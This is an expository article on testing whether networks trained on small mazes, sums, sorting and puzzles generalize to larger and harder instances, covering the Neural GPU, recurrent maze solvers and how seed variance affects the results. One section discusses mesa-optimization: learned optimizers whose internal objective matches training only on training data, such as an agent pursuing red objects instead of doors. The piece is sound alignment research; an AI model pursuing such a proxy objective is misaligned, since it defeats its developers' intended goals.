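# Testing learned algorithms on larger and harder instances than they were trained on

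## The test and the inference it is meant to support

Size extrapolation is the ability of a trained neural network to give correct answers on problems larger than any in its training data. Researchers test it on tasks with exact answers, such as mazes, sums, sorting and graph puzzles, because they can make these problems as large as they like and still check the result. When the input is a sequence, they usually call it length generalization.

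Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on pictures of mazes of 9 × 9 squares, each paired with a picture of the correct path. They then tested it on mazes of 59 × 59 squares, about 43 times the area, and it drew the whole path correctly in about 97% of them. They concluded that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm". An earlier paper from the same group, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), describes a similar aim of training a network to encode a scalable method instead of memorizing a mapping from inputs to outputs. The claim that the network learned an algorithm is an inference from the measured 97%, and it takes more steps than it appears to.

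### Terms, on a small maze

An instance is one concrete problem from a task, here one maze with its start and goal. The maze below has nine cells, with the start at a and the goal at i. Lines mark open passages, and walls separate all other neighbouring cells.

```
a---b---c
    |   |
d---e   f
|   |
g   h---i
```

The path is a, b, e, h, i. The maze has no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. The 9 × 9 training mazes had the same form, with 25 cells in a 5 × 5 lattice. They measure 9 × 9 because the walls and passages between cells take up squares too (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*).

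Memorization means storing the answer to each training instance. A network that had only stored the answer to the maze above could not solve any other. An ordinary test on fresh mazes of the training size already rules this out, because a 5 × 5 lattice admits 557,568,000 different loop-free mazes and the training set held 50,000. The test on larger mazes therefore has to detect something less crude than memorization.

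The more likely explanation is a heuristic, a rule that is right on many instances of a distribution but not on every instance of the task. "Go down if you can, otherwise right" solves the maze above. With a wall between e and h and a passage between f and i, the path becomes a, b, c, f, i, but the rule leads to e, which is now a dead end. A network can also combine many such rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models do arithmetic and found a "bag of heuristics", a set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and that together produce the answer. The paper classifies this as neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

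An algorithm is a procedure that is correct on every instance of a stated class, given enough steps. Dead-end filling, a standard method for mazes, shows why the class matters. It repeatedly walls up any cell that has only one open passage, except the start and the goal, until no such cell remains. In the diagram, it walls up f and g first, then c and d, which leaves the path. This works on every loop-free maze of any size. On a maze with loops, it can stop too early and leave a loop in the answer, because a cell on a loop always keeps two open passages.

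Search means generating several candidate plans or paths, evaluating them and choosing among them. A solver that searches the maze above reaches b and then holds two partial paths, one through c and one through e. It extends both, drops the branches that hit dead ends and keeps the one that reaches i. Dead-end filling never holds candidate paths, so it does not search in this sense.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple model, such as logistic regression, can read the coming actions off the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. For search, they also require several partial or complete plans, some evaluation of where each leads,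 and selection of the best. They drew this distinction because earlier work had claimed that the network they studied, which plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, plans internally, but had not defined precisely what that meant. They found that the network represents a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that it does no explicit search.

### Size and difficulty

Size is how large the input is, such as the side length of a grid, the number of nodes in a graph, or the number of digits in a sum. Difficulty is how much dependent computation an instance needs, meaning steps that cannot start until earlier ones have finished. The two often increase together and are easy to confuse.

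Size and difficulty can also vary independently. A 59 × 59 maze is large but trivial if the start and the goal are neighbours with an open passage between them. A corridor of a thousand cells with no forks has a long solution but requires no choices. In chess, the board always has 64 squares, while puzzles range from obvious to very hard. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 on the chess site Lichess and tested them on higher-rated ones. Those ratings are based on the successes and failures of human players, so they track what people find hard, which may not match the number of steps a computation needs. Solution length is a more direct measure, and so is lookahead, the number of steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right first move from the wrong ones.

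### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the reasoning from a good score on large instances to a search procedure inside the network goes like this:

1. A memorized or size-bound shortcut fails on instances larger than those in training.
2. This network succeeds on larger instances.
3. So it computes something that does not depend on size.
4. What solves the task at every size is the general algorithm for it.
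5. For a planning task, that algorithm is search.

Not everyone who runs the test follows the list to the end. Bansal and colleagues, for example, stop at the fourth line in their claim about mazes. But this kind of inference is common enough that Taufeeque and colleagues describe previous work as treating strong performance outside the training distribution as evidence of algorithmic reasoning.

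**Shortcuts fail on larger instances.** This premise is plainly true of a lookup table. It is often true of a network whose answer depends on absolute position: *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) includes a theorem that a network which reads a position, or whose internal state drifts with length, can fit all the training inputs and fail beyond them. But the premise must also cover heuristics, which need not depend on size. The rule "go down if possible, otherwise right" can be applied to a maze of any size. Such a rule usually fails on larger instances because it has more chances to make a mistake. If it picks the right passage at 90% of forks, independently each time, it gets through 3 forks with probability 0.9³, about 73%, and through 30 forks with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4%. If the shortcut is right more often on the larger instances, however, the premise can be false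 and the test can reward the shortcut.

**The network succeeds.** This premise can be checked by measurement, but the measurement takes care. Schwarzschild and colleagues use a strict criterion, counting a maze as solved only if the output matches the labelled path exactly. The large instances must also be difficult. An algorithm, as defined above, is right on every instance of its class, so if a network scores 97%, a defender of the inference must attribute the other 3% to too few steps or numerical noise rather than to the procedure itself.

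Success at 59 × 59 shows that the network works at one more finite size, which does not establish that its computation is independent of size. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes a machine that learns from sequences of up to 40 symbols and is then correct, in most runs, on sequences of up to 500. The accompanying proof covers lengths up to 2,310, the range of the machine's internal clocks. A test that ends at 500 cannot distinguish a procedure with a limit like that from one with no limit. The inference also requires that there be no size leakage, which is information about an instance's size or required number of steps that reaches the network and helps it succeed without solving the task.

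The inference also requires that only size changed. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers. All of them became perfect at that length. Depending on its initial weights, each had learned one of two solutions, and only one of these kept working on longer lists. The other also failed on short lists if the numbers were consecutive integers. Closely spaced numbers are rare in a random list of 16 but become unavoidable as the list fills up the available range, so the longer lists exposed a weakness with close spacing rather than length itself. A change in the mix of instances could also hide a weakness, and passing the test would then be little evidence about how the algorithm handles size.

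Supporting the fourth premise, that what works at every size is the general algorithm, requires test instances that vary in more than size, and probably a look inside the network. A task can have many algorithms, and one that works at every size may still fail on some instances. Dead-end filling, for example, is right on loop-free mazes of every size but can go wrong on a small maze with one loop. Knutson and colleagues take learning an algorithm to mean learning "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". They use "emulate" for something weaker, where a network's outputs agree with those of a known algorithm, and they note a stronger standard, where the intermediate steps agree too. They also concede that it is unclear which changes to the test instances are reasonable to demand. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) observes that most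 work on networks trained to execute algorithms checks only the outputs on larger or shifted inputs. It gives evidence that a correctly sorted list does not show that the network carried out the sorting procedure it was supposed to learn.

**For planning, the algorithm is search.** The intuition behind this premise is a good one. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, point out that a simple function will struggle to predict accurately over a combinatorial space such as all chess positions, whereas a planner can work out each position as it comes up. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turn a similar thought into a toy model. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization and faces $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$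 of the budget on a network that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself at run time. The rest goes into ready-made responses, spread over all $N$ instances. The best split is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If $f$ is smooth, another bit of run-time optimization is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training. They also argue from brevity. A general path-finder has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a training process that favors short descriptions strongly enough might arrive at the path-finder even from a single maze.

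Both arguments give reasons why training might favour working out the answer over storing it. They do not show that training would favour search among competing candidates, because dead-end filling also works out the answer and is also short. The premise requires a task with no general method of that kind, and mazes have one. Sokoban fits the premise better because it is PSPACE-complete, so very probably no fast method solves every level. But this also weakens the fourth premise, since a network with a modest number of steps very probably cannot solve every level either, with or without search.

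Researchers also disagree about whether behaviour can establish that a system plans or optimizes. Guez and colleagues take what they call a behaviourist approach and look for three signs of planning: generalizing across many situations, learning from little data, and doing better with extra thinking time. They question whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. On their view, passing the test is part of what it means to plan. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, a score on larger instances cannot settle the fifth premise by itself.

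### Why people who study mesa-optimization want such a test

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimization for the case where training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. Training searches for weights that give a low error, and the resulting mesa-optimizer searches over outputs or plans, scoring them against an objective represented inside it. That objective may agree with the training objective only on the training data. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate just as competently to the red objects. They expected mesa-optimizers to be hard to identify, because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and because researchers can see only part of what happens inside a network. A simple test on larger puzzles would therefore be very useful for finding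 examples. A researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI describes one such test in the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, running the maze network of Bansal and colleagues on a larger maze while looking for networks that plan, "in order to have examples of mesa-optimizers". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) have since concluded in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from FAR AI, that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, with the Sokoban network as their example. They based this conclusion on the network's weights and activations, not on its scores on larger levels.

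### What the network needs before anyone can run the test

A network can be tested on larger instances only if it accepts larger inputs. A fully convolutional network does, because it applies the same small filters at every position of a picture and returns an output with the same dimensions as the input. A final layer with a fixed number of inputs prevents a network from accepting larger pictures, and the Sokoban network has such a layer.

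The network also needs enough sequential steps. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so the longest chain of dependent computation is fixed once training ends. A weight-tied recurrent network gets around this by applying one block of layers repeatedly. Bansal and colleagues write theirs as

$$f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))),$$

where $p$ turns the maze $x$ into an array of features, $r$ is the repeated block, $m$ is the number of repetitions and $h$ turns the final features into an answer. They trained with at most 30 repetitions and raised $m$ for the larger mazes. One can see why. In their best version each repetition contains five convolutional layers, and a layer with 3 × 3 filters carries information one pixel further, so 30 repetitions carry it about 150 pixels. The pictures draw each square of the maze two pixels wide, which makes that about 75 squares. No path in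 a 9 × 9 maze is longer than 49 squares, while a path in a 59 × 59 maze can in principle reach 1,799. A network that follows corridors square by square may need far more repetitions than it ever had in training.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process a sequence of tokens, and each layer uses an operation called attention to pass information between tokens. The same weights apply to every token, so a transformer can in principle process sequences longer than those it was trained on. Most transformers also receive a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position, and beyond the training length this signal can take values that did not occur in training. Gatmiry and colleagues left it out of their sorting networks because, they argued, a model that encodes absolute position cannot generalize to longer sequences. A standard transformer has a fixed number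 of layers, and it gains sequential steps mainly by writing out intermediate results as additional tokens.

Graph networks store a list of numbers for each node and update it in rounds, using messages from neighbouring nodes and the same update rule at every node. They can process graphs of any size, and running them for more rounds gives them more computation steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite an early success from 2018, in which Selsam and colleagues trained a message-passing network on small constraint-satisfaction problems and solved larger ones by letting it pass more messages.

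## Adding and multiplying long numbers with the Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, a neural network design, passed one of the early tests of size extrapolation by a wide margin. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, reported that such networks could be almost perfect on random 100-digit numbers and still get 2 × 2 wrong if both 2s had enough zeros in front of them. The networks also failed on sums with long carries, and simple arithmetic shows why the first test did not reveal that problem.

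### One block, applied once per input symbol

The Neural GPU is a weight-tied recurrent network built from convolutions. Its input is a string of symbols: the digits of one number, a plus or times sign, and the digits of the other number. For two numbers of $d$ bits, the string has $n = 2d + 1$ symbols. The network turns each symbol into a list of 24 numbers and writes these lists into the first column of an array that is $n$ cells long and 4 cells wide. It then updates the whole array $n$ times and reads the answer from the first column. Each update applies two layers of the form

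$$s' = u \odot s + (1 - u) \odot \tanh(U * (r \odot s) + B).$$

Here $s$ is the array, $*$ is a convolution with 3 × 3 filters, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $U$ and $B$ are learned weights. The layer uses further filters to compute the gates $u$ and $r$ from $s$, as arrays of values between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its old value where $u$ is close to 1, and takes a new value that depends on its neighbours where $u$ is close to 0.

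The network has about 30,000 parameters, whatever the length of the input. The input's length determines the number of steps, which grows from 41 for two 20-bit numbers to 4,001 for two 2,000-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule. Cellular automata can multiply two $n$-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to $n$, so the Neural GPU plausibly has enough steps for a correct multiplication algorithm.

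Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on 10,000 random examples of each length, starting with short numbers and moving to longer ones when the network got most of them right. On 2,000-bit numbers, their best networks produced every bit correctly in every test case, for both addition and multiplication. A recurrent network with a stack for memory got 88% of 100-bit sums right and no 200-bit sums. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, fell to 73% on 25-bit sums even with an attention mechanism. Kaiser and Sutskever could not test much beyond 2,000 bits for technical reasons.

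This result is good evidence that the network can bring digits together across longer distances than it saw in training. The two numbers follow one another in the input, so digits in the same column of a sum are $d + 1$ symbols apart. That distance is 21 in the longest training examples and 2,001 in the longest tests. But adding also requires carrying, and success on longer numbers is much weaker evidence that the network can do that.

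### Long carries and leading zeros

Price and colleagues used both binary and decimal numbers. They taught the Neural GPU decimal multiplication, which Kaiser and Sutskever had not managed, by using larger networks and training them first in base 2, then base 4 and finally base 10. Their networks were right on more than 99% of random inputs much longer than those in training, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as an error.

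They then tried inputs with a particular structure. In the sum below, the rightmost column produces a carry, which moves left through each column until it reaches the two zeros at the far left.

```
carries    1 1 1 1 1 1 1
           0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1     127
         + 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1       1
           ---------------
           1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     128
```

The networks typically failed when a binary carry had to travel more than about 20 steps. In decimal addition, most stopped working reliably after 6 steps. Price and colleagues tried to fix this by putting long carries into the training data. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than 20 steps. The resulting networks usually handled carries of 20 steps but not 30, even though they could go from 20-digit numbers to random 100-digit numbers.

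Multiplication networks had similar trouble with long carries and with very symmetric numbers. The most striking failures involved leading zeros. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but returned a long string of wrong digits when each 2 came after 99 zeros. It still got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right with the same padding. Another network, chosen at random, failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of padded single digits. These inputs are long, but multiplying them requires almost no steps that depend on earlier ones, so difficulty cannot explain the failures. The inputs are extremely unusual, however, since a random 100-digit string begins with 99 zeros about once in $10^{99}$ draws.

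### How rare a long carry is

In a binary sum, a column passes on an incoming carry if it contains one 0 and one 1, which happens in two of the four equally likely cases. A carry of $k$ steps therefore has a probability of about $2^{-k}$. In decimal, the column's two digits must add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do, so the probability is about $10^{-k}$. The networks typically start to fail at carries of 20 steps in binary and 6 in decimal, both of which have a probability of about one in a million. This suggests that the networks learned to carry about as far as the random training examples required.

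A carry of 30 binary steps has a probability of about $2^{-30}$, or one in 1.07 billion. A test set of 1,000 random sums of 2,000 bits has about two million columns in which such a carry could start, so the chance that it contains even one is about 0.2%. Making the numbers longer adds little to the length of the longest carry. According to *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition* (2002), the longest carry in a sum of two random $n$-bit numbers has an expected length of $\log_2 n$ plus a bounded term. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, credit Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann with an upper bound of $\log_2 n$ in 1946. Since $\log_2 n$ is about 4 at 20 bits and about 11 at 2,000 bits, a hundredfold increase in size adds about 7 steps to the expected longest carry. Random 20-bit sums can already contain carries of 11 steps, and 10,000 such training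 examples would include at least a few dozen of them.

A larger random instance is not necessarily a harder one. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a small cellular automaton for binary addition on 16-bit inputs and let it run until its cells stopped changing. A random sum of 1,024 bits took 10 steps, and a random sum of a million bits took 22. Adding 1 to a string of a million 1s took 1,000,001 steps. Wei trained the automaton on the correct local rule, so its perfect score is weak evidence about what a network would learn from sums and answers alone. But the step counts show that a random sum requires little computation in which each step depends on the one before.

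A heuristic can take advantage of this. Suppose a rule works out each digit of a decimal sum from its own column and the six columns to the right, and guesses if all six would pass a carry on. It has to guess any given digit with a probability of one in a million. Over a 100-digit sum, the chance of having to guess is at most about 0.01%, so the rule gets at least 99.99% of random sums right. Like "go down if you can, otherwise right" in a maze, the rule can be applied at any size but is not a correct algorithm. The experiments of Price and colleagues measured behaviour, so they do not establish that the Neural GPU computes something like this. They do show that a score above 99% on random numbers is not evidence against it.

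The same thing happens in newer networks, even with the length of the numbers held fixed. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained small masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden digits in any order, to add 32-digit numbers. With standard training, a model got all of the ordinary sums right and 99.2% of those in which at least 28 consecutive columns pass on a carry. A second model with the same design and data, but trained with more weight on digits that were already easy for it, scored 99.9% on ordinary sums and 2.6% on the long carries. If tested only on random sums, the two models would have seemed about equally good.

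For small inputs, one can test every case. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained cellular automata, close relatives of the Neural GPU, to add 8-bit numbers. The models reached 100% accuracy on random inputs during training, but when Zhechev and Walas ran two of them on all 65,536 input pairs, they found 7 errors in one and 6 in the other. A random test of 1,000 pairs would have had about a 10% chance of finding any of the 7. They also found something like the carrying procedure taught in school inside the models. A wave moves from column to column, taking about 3.5 steps for each, and switching off one channel made most sums with long carries wrong but left most sums without carries correct. So a network can have a recognizable mechanism for carrying and still add some pairs incorrectly.

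Long numbers can't be tested exhaustively, so researchers have to choose hard instances deliberately. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, report that the Neural GPU handles at least 2,000 bits on random inputs, but at most 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication on structured ones. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), the same group trained small networks on step-by-step records of a correct procedure, extracted a finite set of rules from each trained network, and proved that these rules add or multiply correctly at every length. Extending the proofs from the rules to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which the group supports with experiments. This training also provides much more information than the pairs of problems and answers that the Neural GPU received, so its success does not show that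 the Neural GPU could have learned the same thing from its own data.

### Variation between random seeds

Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each result, varying six training settings and the random seed, which fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Usually only a few of the 729 worked without error on 2,000-bit numbers, although many worked on 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports a similar success rate for binary multiplication. In 7,290 random trials, 28 networks had an error below 1%, and adding noise to the training updates raised that number to 58.

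Price and colleagues isolated the effect of the seed by training one decimal addition model with 1,121 seeds and recording the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. This threshold was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with hardly any in between. About 1% reached 52 or more, and the best reached 112. From how the number of networks fell at higher thresholds, the researchers roughly estimated that finding one that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million attempts.

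Someone who trained a single network on this task would therefore most likely have got one that breaks at 7 to 9 digits. They would have needed about 53 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one network from the better group. Random 100-digit sums would hardly have helped to tell the groups apart, because carries of even 7 digits almost never occur in them.

This limits what one trained network can show. A single success can show that a design and training method are able to produce a network that does well on the test, but measuring how often they do so takes many seeds. Price and colleagues therefore ran about 15 seeds of each version on each of 13 tasks and compared the fraction that passed. Picking the best of several hundred networks is a reasonable way to look for a good one, but if the test used to pick them contains no long carries, it selects for something other than carrying.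 A single failure is equally limited evidence, because with these odds even five seeds would all miss the better group about three times in four. Someone could then wrongly conclude that the design cannot learn longer carries.

Comparing seeds also helps distinguish kinds of error. Price and colleagues found that networks from different seeds failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging their outputs removes these errors, but all of the networks failed on long carries. The errors on padded products look like accidents of particular runs. The carry errors probably come from something the runs had in common, and an obvious candidate is the scarcity of long carries in the training data.

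Better designs reduced the variation without removing the errors. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) changed the layers and the training method, and all five of their networks then got nearly all output bits right when multiplying 200-bit numbers. At 2,000 bits, two of the five still got more than 99% of the bits right. But a 4,000-bit answer can be 99% correct and still have 40 wrong bits, and many of the answers contained at least one error. The best network got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short problems, sometimes on ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins wrote that it was not clear why some models generalize and others do not.

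Large differences between seeds are still common. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes, the models' accuracy on 40-digit numbers split into a high and a low cluster. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) also reports high variance between seeds at 100 digits. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained a recurrent network to keep a running total modulo 5 over sequences of up to 40 numbers. At length 80, accuracy across seven seeds averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

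## Mazes from 9 × 9 to 801 × 801

Mazes are a better test than random sums of whether a network can keep a computation going for longer than it had to in training. The route from start to goal tends to grow with the maze, so a larger maze usually requires a much longer chain of dependent steps. Making a random sum longer adds very little to its longest chain.

### The first test, at 13 × 13

Schwarzschild and colleagues gave their networks a colour picture of a maze with black walls, a red start and a green goal. To be counted correct, a network had to mark every pixel on the path and no others. They generated the mazes by depth-first search, which starts in one cell of a fully walled grid, moves to an unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between the two, and backs up when every neighbour has been visited. Each cell joins the maze only once, so the mazes have no loops. They trained the networks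 on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13 × 13.

After training on smaller mazes, weight-tied recurrent networks solved more of the larger mazes than feed-forward networks with the same number of layers but separate weights in each. With 20 layers, the recurrent networks solved 12.7% and the feed-forward networks 7.9%. With 44 layers, they solved 29.7% and 22.5%, respectively. Both kinds solved more than 97% of the larger mazes when trained on mazes of that size, so feed-forward networks are able to solve them.

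Sharing weights gave a modest advantage at equal depth, but running the recurrent networks for longer helped more. Networks trained with 20 repetitions of their block solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes when tested with 20 repetitions and more than 70% when tested with 25.

Extra repetitions also enlarge the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given output pixel, and this might explain why the networks improved. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this explanation on another task, prefix sums modulo two, in which the input is a string of bits and each output bit indicates whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After training on 32 bits, recurrent networks got more than 90% of longer strings right with extra repetitions. Feed-forward networks with an equally large receptive field did far worse, and even networks of 132 to 528 layers got at most 53% of 40-bit strings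 right.

Dilated filters skip pixels, so they reach further with the same number of layers. On mazes, they raised the accuracy of 36-layer recurrent networks from 23% to 51% and of 36-layer feed-forward networks from 18% to 27%, so reach matters in shallow networks. But reach can't explain the gain from 20 to 25 repetitions, because a network with 20 repetitions already has 84 layers, each of which carries information one pixel further, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide.

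Schwarzschild and colleagues padded the small training mazes to 32 pixels wide, the same width as the test pictures. The input array therefore stayed the same size even though the test mazes were larger.

They also needed a rule for when to stop, so they used the output from the repetition with the highest average confidence over all pixels. This rule does not require the correct answer, so it would work on a maze whose solution nobody knows. They needed a rule because extra repetitions can introduce errors. In one of their examples, the output matched the correct path at the seventh repetition, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth.

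### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal and colleagues use the term "overthinking" for when a recurrent network reaches a correct answer and then loses it as it keeps running. On 13 × 13 mazes, the accuracy of networks with the original design peaked at about 86% after roughly 40 repetitions and then collapsed. This makes it hard to solve mazes that need hundreds of repetitions.

One possible cause is that the original network receives the maze only once. After that, everything it needs to know about the walls has to survive in its internal features, and small distortions can build up with each repetition. Bansal and colleagues therefore supply the maze again every time, which they call recall. If $\phi_k$ stands for the features after $k$ repetitions, the network computes

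$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]), \qquad \phi_0 = p(x),$$

where $[\phi_{k-1}, x]$ stacks the picture $x$ on top of the previous features. An extra convolutional layer reduces the stack to its former size.

Another possible cause is the training target. If training always checks the answer after exactly 30 repetitions, the network can learn behaviour tied to the count, such as a step that it performs only at the fifth repetition. Bansal and colleagues discourage this with a progressive loss. With a maximum of $m$ repetitions, each training update goes as follows:

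1. Draw a random number $n$ from 0 to $m - 1$, and a random number $k$ from 1 to $m - n$.
2. Run the network for $n$ repetitions without recording what is needed to compute gradients.
3. Treat the resulting features as a new starting point, run $k$ more repetitions, and measure the error of the answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$.
4. Separately, run all $m$ repetitions from the beginning and measure that error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$.
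5. Adjust the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$.

With $n = 12$ and $k = 7$, for example, the network has to turn whatever it had after 12 repetitions into a good answer after 7 more. Since both numbers keep changing, counting repetitions does not help. A coarse search on each task set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for prefix sums.

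The table gives the highest accuracy that Bansal and colleagues report for each combination at any number of repetitions. The chess column is for puzzles slightly harder than those in training.

| Network | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 512-bit prefix sums | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Recurrent | 86% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86% | 0% | 11% | 82% |
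| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| Recurrent, both | 99.9% | 97% | 97% | 83% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. No network without it solved a single 59 × 59 maze. Adding the progressive loss to recall raised the score on those mazes from 83% to 97%. On prefix sums, adding the loss hardly changed the best accuracy but cut the repetitions needed to reach it from 466 to 237. Choosing the best number of repetitions afterwards requires the correct answers, but this matters little for networks with both recall and the progressive loss, because their accuracy stays almost flat after it peaks.

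It is less clear why the progressive loss helps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, studied transformers that apply one block in a loop, on a task where the network steps through the states of a small machine. The networks received their input again at every loop, but those trained to answer at loop 32 fell from 100% accuracy at that loop to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64, so recall does not always prevent overthinking.

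Zhou and colleagues then adapted the progressive loss to this task and compared it with a version that used the same random stopping points but computed gradients through every loop. Two of three networks failed to learn the task with the progressive loss. All three learned it with full gradients, and they kept 98% of their answers at loop 64. This suggests that the benefit comes from the random stopping points, at least for these transformers. But three seeds on a different task are weak evidence about the maze networks, where the progressive loss was clearly associated with better scores.

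### Larger mazes and longer strings

The prefix-sum result is more informative than a similar score on random addition would be. Flipping one input bit flips every later output bit, so the last output bit for a 512-bit string always depends on all 512 input bits. A rule that looked only at the last few positions would get later output bits right about half the time, whereas a similar rule for addition would almost always be right.

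The 97% average for mazes leaves out some networks, because Bansal and colleagues excluded any that got less than 99% of their training examples right. This removed one in five of the maze networks with recall. In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) retrained the design with both remedies from ten random seeds. The networks averaged 91% at 59 × 59, with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is consistent with nine networks at about 99.8% and one at about 13%. As with the Neural GPU, judging the design from a single training run could be misleading.

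Esteves and colleagues also tested mazes in smaller pictures, 61 pixels wide instead of 124, which seem to be the same mazes drawn with thinner lines. On these smaller pictures, the networks of Bansal and colleagues averaged 43%. NeuralSolver, a recurrent network with about a fifteenth as many parameters, averaged 99.97% on them and 100% on the original pictures. So the way a maze is drawn can affect one network's results far more than another's.

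At 201 × 201, Bansal and colleagues ran the network for 2,000 repetitions on each of 100 mazes, and it solved 74. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. The network can't have marked a whole dead end as part of the path in any of these mazes, because even the shortest dead end is two squares of four pixels each, which would make at least eight wrong pixels. The strict score of 74% therefore understates how well the network found the route, although an exact algorithm would not make these errors.

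The 801 × 801 result comes from a single maze, shown as an example. The main text lists 20,000 repetitions and the caption lists 10,000, but both list a depth of 100,004 layers, which is consistent with 20,000. Solving one maze shows that the network can stay stable for that many repetitions, but it doesn't establish a success rate.

Networks that solved mazes of an intermediate size did not always solve larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced the progressive loss with one that gave later repetitions more weight. The networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes. Someone who had tested only up to 33 × 33, more than 13 times the area of the training mazes, might well have concluded that the networks had learned a scalable algorithm.

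### Changing the maze halfway through

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with networks while they were running. They let a network work on one 13 × 13 maze for 50 repetitions, then replaced its features with those from a different maze while leaving the original picture in place. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in 97% of cases, or nearly 100% if they were also trained with the progressive loss. They also recovered after the experimenters set all the features to zero. When the goal moved two steps closer to the start, they found the new path within a few repetitions.

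Networks without recall scored 0% on the feature swap. This was unavoidable because the swap removed the features of the original maze, which were their only information about it.

Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after the network had finished computing prefix sums. The time the network took to recover increased linearly with the flipped bit's distance from the end of the string, as one would expect if a correction travels along the string from that bit at a constant speed.

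These tests are good evidence that the answer depends on the maze currently in the input, not on the number of repetitions or an answer fixed early in the run. They are much weaker evidence about which procedure produces the answer, since a heuristic that kept rereading the maze would also recover. The networks' features also changed less and less with each repetition when the input was random noise, so features that settle in this way don't show that a network has found a path.

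The visible answer also doesn't reveal everything the network is doing. Zhou and colleagues took the released maze network and froze the features at each pixel as soon as that pixel's answer appeared. The network then solved none of 32 mazes. When they froze each pixel four repetitions later, it solved all 32. For a few repetitions after a pixel looks finished, its features still change in ways that the rest of the computation depends on. Watching the path emerge in the output, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, can therefore mislead us about how the network computes it.

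### Path independence

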